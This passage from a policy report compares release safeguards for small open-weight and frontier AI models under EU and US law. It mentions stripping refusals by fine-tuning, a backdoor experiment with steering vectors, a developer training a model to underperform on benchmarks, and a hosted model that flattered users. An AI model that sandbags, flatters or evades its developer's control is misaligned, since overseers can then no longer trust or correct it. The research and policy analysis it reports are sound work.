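# Should a small public AI model face the same release safeguards as a frontier system?

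## What "blast radius" and "safety gating" mean for an AI model

Safety gating is the set of conditions that an AI model must meet before its developer releases it or widens access to it. Typical conditions are tests for dangerous capabilities, built-in safeguards, outside review and access in stages. Blast radius, a term from security engineering, is the extent of the damage if someone misuses or compromises the model, or if it fails. Developers designed most of these gates for their largest models, and people disagree about how many a small model needs when anyone can download or use it.

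Suppose two models are ready in the same week. One has 4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, and its developer plans to publish the file. The other is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and customers will reach it only through its developer's servers. Someone has to decide what checks each model must pass before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice across developers and jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

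### Size, training compute and the two senses of "public"

A small model has roughly 30 billion parameters or fewer and runs on consumer hardware. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 2 gigabytes, which is small enough for a laptop to run.

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts. Such a model contains many separate blocks of parameters and a router that picks a few blocks for each token (a word or piece of a word). The total count includes every block, while the active count includes only the parameters used to produce one token. A model with 100 billion total and 5 billion active parameters does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model. But it isn't a small model, because all 100 billion parameters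 have to be held in memory, which takes about 50 gigabytes even after compression.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (active parameters, for a mixture of experts) times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. A model with fewer parameters can therefore take more compute to train, which matters because several laws set their thresholds in FLOP.

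"Public" has two meanings as well. A developer can publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights private and let anyone use the model as a hosted service. Neither choice depends on size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight and about four times the size limit for a small model, while many small models are available only through a company's servers. A model can also be public in both ways. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Z.ai, which can safeguard its own hosted service but cannot control what someone does with the same weights at home.

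### Blast radius, from servers to models

Limiting the damage from a break-in is an old aim in computer security. The US National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) made it the first category of a research agenda. Google's handbook for security engineers compares controlling the blast radius to building compartments in a ship so that one hole does not sink it. If a photo service and a chat service run under separate accounts, an attacker who takes over one account cannot read the other service's data. According to the handbook, the barriers should contain accidents as well as attackers.

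The term "blast radius" moved into AI with agents, language models connected to tools that let them act on other systems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents get and use permissions, uses it for the way a malicious action spreads through connected components. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to authorise anything new. An agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools determine that radius, and a warning in its instructions does not reduce it.

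All of these definitions assume a running system whose owner can change its boundaries. But a developer who releases a model hands it to strangers who will build their own systems. For a released model, "blast radius" therefore has to include what the model can do, how far it spreads, what it can act on, and whether anyone can take it back.

Capability is the part that size is supposed to predict, but the prediction is rough, because better training data or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) can make a small model much more capable than older ones of the same size. Capability is also a property of the model itself, while the other three parts depend on its surroundings. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes a similar distinction, treating safe release as depending on both the model and the ecosystem around it.

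Reach is the number of people, businesses and products that use a model or its copies, and it multiplies the harm from anything that goes wrong. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model affects every agent built on it. The host of a model can count its users, but for open weights there are mostly download figures. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. It is hard to infer reach from downloads, because one may be an automated test and another may be used in a product with thousands of customers.

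Tool access is what a model can act on, such as files, code execution, email, payments and the internet. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model. The tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, though Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools. An agent that can only reason may deceive its user, but it cannot delete a database. Stein traces cases of deleted databases and exposed patient records to tools that allowed irreversible actions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes critical records. The host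 of the frontier model can make at least some decisions about tools and approval for all its users, but whoever runs the 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop makes them alone.

The last factor is reversibility, meaning whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. A developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads or publishing a safer replacement. Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on whether it is hosted or open-weight, regardless of size. Critics raise this point against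 any scheme based on reach and tools alone.

The frontier model in the example is far more capable and may have many more users, but its developer can count those users, restrict the model's tools and switch it off. The laptop model can do less, but its developer gives up all three abilities on the day of publication.

### The gates, and what a download does to them

A developer meets the gates in roughly this order, although some of the safeguards have to go in during training.

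| Gate | What happens | After the weights are downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Testers measure whether the model can help with a stated dangerous task, such as breaking into a network | The result describes the original file, and modified copies may differ |
| Adversarial fine-tuning tests | Testers retrain the model as an attacker would and measure again | The result still applies, up to the effort the testers put in |
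| Safeguards | The developer filters training data, trains the model to refuse, and adds content filters around it | Data filtering can hold; refusals come off cheaply; users can switch the content filters off |
| Outside review | Independent testers examine the model | The findings stand but can no longer stop the release |
| Staged access | The developer opens the model to a few users, then to more | No effect on anyone who has the file |
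| Monitoring | The developer watches use, checks who customers are and blocks abusers | The developer sees almost none of the use |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, chosen set of examples, is the main reason for the results in the last column. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an attacker needs only dozens of examples and a few minutes to undo current protections against tampering. A test of the model as released is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after a determined user has fine-tuned it. The institute, a government body that studies and tests AI systems, recommends giving auditors full access to the weights so they can do the harmful fine-tuning themselves and measure the worst case.

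Its other preferred technique is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for an attacker to extract. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found this more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. The wider record is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite successes in reducing what models know about biological threats, one failed attempt on gpt-oss, and weak results for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer may also discover only at the end of training that the filter let too much through, and may then have to start again, which costs far less for a 4-billion-parameter model than for a frontier one.

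Outside review and staged access can work together. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access after a critical report. This arrangement depends on the weights staying private in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

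After a model is downloaded, monitoring becomes the responsibility of whoever runs it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies that run open weights to supply their own input filters, output moderation and access limits. A careful company will do so, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will not, which leaves only the gates the developer applied before publishing.

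### GPT-2, a "large" model of 1.5 billion parameters

The best-known early case of release gating involved a model that would now count as very small. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. The EFF, a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and objected to hints of danger without evidence.

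OpenAI then released larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and, according to the technology news site Synced (2019), the full model on 5 November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staged the release because text tends to become more coherent as models grow, and the company could study how people used a smaller version before deciding on the next. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the larger versions under agreement. But OpenAI published the weights at each stage and could not have recalled them.

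By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

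The finding about misuse rests largely on monitoring of public forums, where OpenAI's staff saw talk of spam and phishing but no code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups would be much harder to spot. It is also unclear whether the nine-month delay prevented any misuse, since a model of that quality may have been of little use to spammers anyway. The meaning of "large" has changed quickly since then. The model OpenAI held back is one-twentieth of the size at which a model now stops counting as small, and less than half the size of the laptop model in the opening example.

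People take four positions on which safety gates that laptop model should have to pass. Some would gate small models more lightly because they expect less harm from them. Others want the same gates for every model that shows the same dangerous capability, whatever its size. A third group would base the conditions on how many people a model reaches and which tools it can operate. A fourth would judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

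## Where laws and company policies draw the line today

Laws draw the line mainly by training compute. The European Union's AI Act imposes light duties at about 10²³ FLOP and heavier ones at 10²⁵, while California, New York and Illinois regulate only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies tend to rely on their own test results. A voluntary federal review in the United States reportedly excludes open-weight models.

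To see where a small model falls, take the 4-billion-parameter laptop model and suppose that its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Six times parameters times tokens gives

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

That amount of training compute is above the EU's lower threshold, but only about a twelfth of its upper threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 1/116 of the American states' threshold. The developer would need to train a model of this size on about 417 trillion tokens to reach the EU's upper threshold.

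A model at the top of the small range, with 30 billion parameters, gets much closer. Training it on the same 36 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would pass 10²⁵ at about 56 trillion tokens and reach 10²⁶ at about ten times that number. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion total parameters but only 5 billion active would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same data, so the law puts it in the same tier as the laptop model even though it is much bigger.

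| Law | Trigger | Main duties | In force | The 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Covered, with fewer duties under a free and open-source licence |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |
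| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework for large developers | January 2026 | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement | January 2027 | Outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Outside |

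### The European Union's two tiers

The lower EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, which is hard for a developer to check. The Commission therefore used compute, which developers can estimate themselves, though it called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It picked 10²³ FLOP as typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. It had proposed a lower figure, but decided after a consultation that models just below 10²³ were mostly university and non-profit research projects, which the Act was not meant to cover.

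The criterion has exceptions in both directions. Even a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10²³ is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

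According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

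A provider does not have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative if it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, the provider must not monetise the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information must all be public. A developer that publishes the weights of its laptop model but forbids modifying them therefore still has all the duties, as does one that offers the model only as a hosted service.

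If the laptop model has a qualifying licence, its developer has only two remaining duties: to have a copyright policy and to summarise the training content. Neither requires the developer to find out whether the model is dangerous.

People who modify the model rarely take on any duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For the laptop model, that is about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 12 trillion tokens of further training. Removing the model's refusals with a few dozen examples takes far less. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

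However, a developer cannot leave the lower tier by shrinking a larger model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that smaller or more efficient variants of a larger general-purpose model still count as general-purpose.

### What puts a model in the EU's upper tier

The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under the current wording, consolidated on 27 July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission must also change that threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

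A provider that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue at the same time that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate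 criterion.

The Commission could in principle designate the laptop model because of how many businesses use it. But the threshold of 10,000 registered business users suits hosted models much better, because a company that downloads the weights may never register with anyone. Meeting the threshold would also settle only one criterion, and the Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

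The provider of an upper-tier model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse. These are the EU duties that most resemble release gating, and they apply to both open-weight and closed models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

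All these obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Proportionality in the EU Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models.

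The safety chapter ties the depth of assessment to the size of the risk. A provider does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a given risk if it can show that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. The provider must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risks acceptable and must know its design and safeguards well. The new model must also meet three conditions for the risk in question: the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference in design, capability or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

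The shortcut suits a company that makes a family of models, because it can fully assess the most capable one, the reference model, and treat weaker ones more lightly. But a model doesn't qualify just because it has fewer parameters, and it can't qualify if it outscores the reference model on a dangerous task. Publishing its weights could also disqualify it if the reference model was hosted.

The Code allows smaller firms simpler ways of complying and lets them ask the AI Office for help with the evaluation requirements. Both provisions depend on the size of the company, so even a large company's smallest model does not qualify. Neither provision matters for the laptop model while it stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the safety chapter does not apply to it.

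### Three American states, one threshold

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

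Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition is narrower and more mechanical than "a model near the top of current capability". The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must meet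 additional requirements.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

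A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The company must summarise the results in each transparency report.

The law is concerned only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

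- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information doesn't count if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Information in a textbook is therefore excluded, but information available only from a rival's open-weight model still counts. The exclusion is narrower than marginal risk as most of its advocates use the term, because they also compare a new release with existing models.

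None of this requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so a company with lenient thresholds could easily comply. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps most of the Californian text, but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement is therefore a condition on release, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's capabilities.

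Illinois has the same 72-hour limit and a similar disclosure statement, and it also requires outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must have a safety framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year from that date, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but has no power to block a model's release.

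New York and Illinois both set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the main penalty clauses in both laws name only large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it under those clauses for failing to do so. In California, too, the attorney general is responsible for enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

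None of the three laws imposes duties on the developer of the laptop model, even if that developer is one of the richest companies in the world, because the duties attach to frontier models and not to everything a frontier developer makes. The laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, so the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold applies to open-weight and hosted models, and publishing the laptop model's weights adds no duties.

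The definitions are less clear for distilled models. They count compute from the original training run and later modifications, but do not mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. A developer could therefore use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher, distil it into a 4-billion-parameter student, and argue that only the student's training counts.

California's legislature knowingly left some models out of its law. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may be needed when they do. New York reused many of California's findings but omitted both of these. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the threshold, but it isn't clear what developers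 would report, since the definition of such an incident refers to frontier models throughout.

California's threshold may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Compute fits the first criterion well because a developer can plan how much to use before training, whereas test results are available only once the model exists.

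### Federal policy, from a reporting rule to a voluntary review

The states took their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government, along with the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

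The lower biological threshold is the clearest case so far of an American rule that deliberately covered small models. At 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the laptop model would have been far below the general threshold, but more than eight times the biological threshold if the developer had trained it mainly on genetic sequences.

The Trump administration has since turned to voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 addressed catastrophic risks from AI, and in early August White House staff and technology companies went through a framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework would focus on the top products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

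Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption that covers only open-weight models made by US companies, and adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If Hess is right, the exemption excludes Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models, although it is hard to see how a voluntary American review would apply to them anyway.

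On either account, the laptop model is exempt both because its weights are public and because it is not a top product. An open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be exempt for the first reason alone, so the exemption is not a concession to small models. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, and they describe an administration that wants to limit security risks without losing the technology race to China. Both considerations favour light regulation, but the exemption also covers the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

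### Small and large models from the same company

A company that makes models of several sizes can test them all with the same methods, so its release decisions show whether it considers small size alone a reason for fewer safeguards. The clearest published comparisons are from 2025.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under its AI Safety Level 2 standard, while its larger models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were under the stricter Level 3. Level 3 added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic said it chose Level 2 because Haiku 4.5 had shown only limited risk of such help in safety tests. It based the decision on those results, though the model's size may well explain them. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so Haiku 4.5 may not be small in the sense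 of 30 billion parameters or fewer.

OpenAI did not relax its safeguards for a smaller model in April 2025. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the company tested both models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither reached the level the company calls "High", and OpenAI put the same monitor for biological risks on both. The "mini" in the name describes a cheaper and faster product, and the company has not disclosed the model's size.

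Gemma 3, which Google released as an open-weight model in March 2025, has published sizes of 1 to 27 billion parameters, all small. Google said that it matches the intensity of its testing to a model's capabilities, and that it often uses thorough tests of stronger models to help assess weaker ones. It made an exception for Gemma 3 because the model had become better at science and mathematics. Google tested whether it could help people make harmful substances and judged the risk low.

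Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's hosted flagship model of the same period, went through a wider set of tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. It crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The comparison with Gemma is awkward because Gemma is both smaller and open-weight.

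All of these are the companies' own accounts, and the companies set the thresholds they tested against. Still, the Gemma tests went beyond anything the compute thresholds would require. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version on about 14 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the larger model it learned from. That is less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold and about a fortieth of the states' threshold.

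## The case for lighter gating of small models

Supporters of lighter gating for small models expect new dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If they are right, a regulator can find each danger early by testing those few models and exempt almost all other developers. Google could afford to test Gemma 3 more thoroughly than any compute threshold required, but a university lab with a model of the same size might decide not to release it if it had to do the same testing.

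Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, makes the simplest version of this case. It addresses what it calls "anticipated" risks, such as a model that could help an amateur build a bioweapon. The models of that time offered little more help with such tasks than a search engine. The most capable language models had consistently used the most training compute, so the first dangerous ones would probably come from the largest training runs too. Transformer suggested a threshold between the training compute of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was then unreleased. Developers would test every model above it, and regulators would restrict only those that proved dangerous. If none did, the threshold could rise for the next generation.

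Without a threshold, developers would have to run dangerous-capability tests on every new model. Transformer accepts that this would catch some dangerous models that a threshold misses. But it would also require thousands of tests on models nobody has reason to fear, and many start-ups could not pay for them.

### Why compute, and why not size

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute rises. Lower loss usually brings more capability. A more capable model can help an attacker more, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more too.

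Each of those links is loose. Some abilities get worse with scale before they get better, others seem to appear suddenly, and the harm depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They prefer it to the alternatives for practical reasons:

- **It is easy to measure.** A developer can calculate one number from the model's design and training data, or from how long its chips ran.
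- **Developers know it before training.** They plan large runs carefully because of the cost, so they can protect the weights against theft from the first day.
- **Outsiders can verify it.** A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the design.
- **Evading it is costly.** With the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, and so a less dangerous one. A developer who wants to stay below a benchmark score can train the model to do badly on the test and keep the ability.

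Training costs also rise with compute. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or earlier experiments. At the same rate, the 4-billion-parameter laptop model would cost about $600,000. A threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP therefore applies mostly to organisations that can afford to comply with it.

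Heim and Koessler considered using parameter count and decided against it. A mixture-of-experts design can multiply the parameters without making the model much more capable, and a developer can prune parameters after training without losing much ability. The European Commission's guidelines show how far size and compute can diverge. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while another with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used eleven times as much data. Only the smaller model exceeds the EU's lower compute threshold.

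The argument supports lighter gating of models trained with little compute. That currently includes nearly all small models, but the argument does not justify the same treatment for a small model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to identify which models need a closer look. They hold that duties should be light and provisional when the measure that triggers them is crude, and can be more burdensome when it is precise. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer might have to take some precautions from the start, such as stronger security for the weights, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

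Other regulators already reserve their most demanding assessments for cases that cross a threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the most demanding risk assessments only from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A model below the compute threshold goes untested because the regulator has judged it too unlikely to be dangerous to be worth testing. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, so other laws would still apply to small models. Copyright and privacy duties would cover every general-purpose model, rules against discrimination would apply wherever an employer or school uses one, and courts would hear claims for damages.

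How low the threshold should be depends on how cautious a regulator wants to be. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and described a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, as very cautious. Such a threshold would leave a wide safety margin but burden many developers whose models turned out to be harmless. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens would fall within that lower range, and the laptop model would fall just below it.

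### Who builds small models, and what researchers do with them

Universities, start-ups and volunteer groups can train or adapt a small model but cannot train a frontier one. The European Commission raised its lower compute threshold to leave out academic and non-profit projects. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure.

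The case is even stronger for people who fine-tune someone else's model. Developers may fine-tune one model many times, and Heim and Koessler argue that repeating the measurements and tests for every version would be impractical. They suggest testing the original model thoroughly, including fine-tuning in the tests, and then testing modified versions only occasionally.

However, a compute threshold exempts Google's small models as well as a university's. The burden on small developers is a good reason to give small organisations lighter duties or public help with testing, but it doesn't affect whether a particular 4-billion-parameter model is dangerous.

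Lighter gating would help research on the models themselves. Studying what happens inside a model requires its weights, and small models make this work cheap. *Position*, by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian, goes further than light gating. It proposes that any lab releasing a frontier model must also publish an "analog", a small model distilled from the large one and trained on the same data for the same objectives.

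The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, that means 5 to 50 billion, so the largest analogs would be too big to count as small in this report. The lab would have one to three months after deploying the frontier model to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, a description of the data, and the distillation scripts. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost under $100,000, and suggest making the first year voluntary.

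The proposal depends on safety methods transferring from small models to large ones. Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, led an experiment in which researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They then found a steering vector, a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to suppress that behaviour. A small neural network translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for the larger model. Both experiments used less than $80 of computing time.

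These results are encouraging, but every model that received a vector was small. To argue that the method would extend to frontier models, Upadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that models of different sizes represent words in similar ways. That evidence falls far short of showing that the method would disarm a backdoor in a frontier model. They acknowledge that the research is at an early stage and that the largest models may have behaviours with no counterpart in a smaller analog.

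Upadhyay and colleagues would also require the lab to check, before publishing an analog, that it does not help people extract the frontier model's capabilities or learn to break its safeguards. This check matters more for an analog than for most small models. If defences transfer from small models to large ones, some attacks probably do too, and an attacker could practise on the analog in private. The researchers also suggest output filters, but users can switch these off.

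### What a compute threshold fails to count

Critics of compute thresholds point to ways of making a model more capable without adding to its official compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate the effect of four of them. Their figures are rough, since most come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings. The last column shows how the Commission's guidelines, published after the paper, treat each method.

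| Technique | Estimated effect | Does it count towards the EU's upper threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Yes |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute for the same ability | The student's training does, the teacher's does not |
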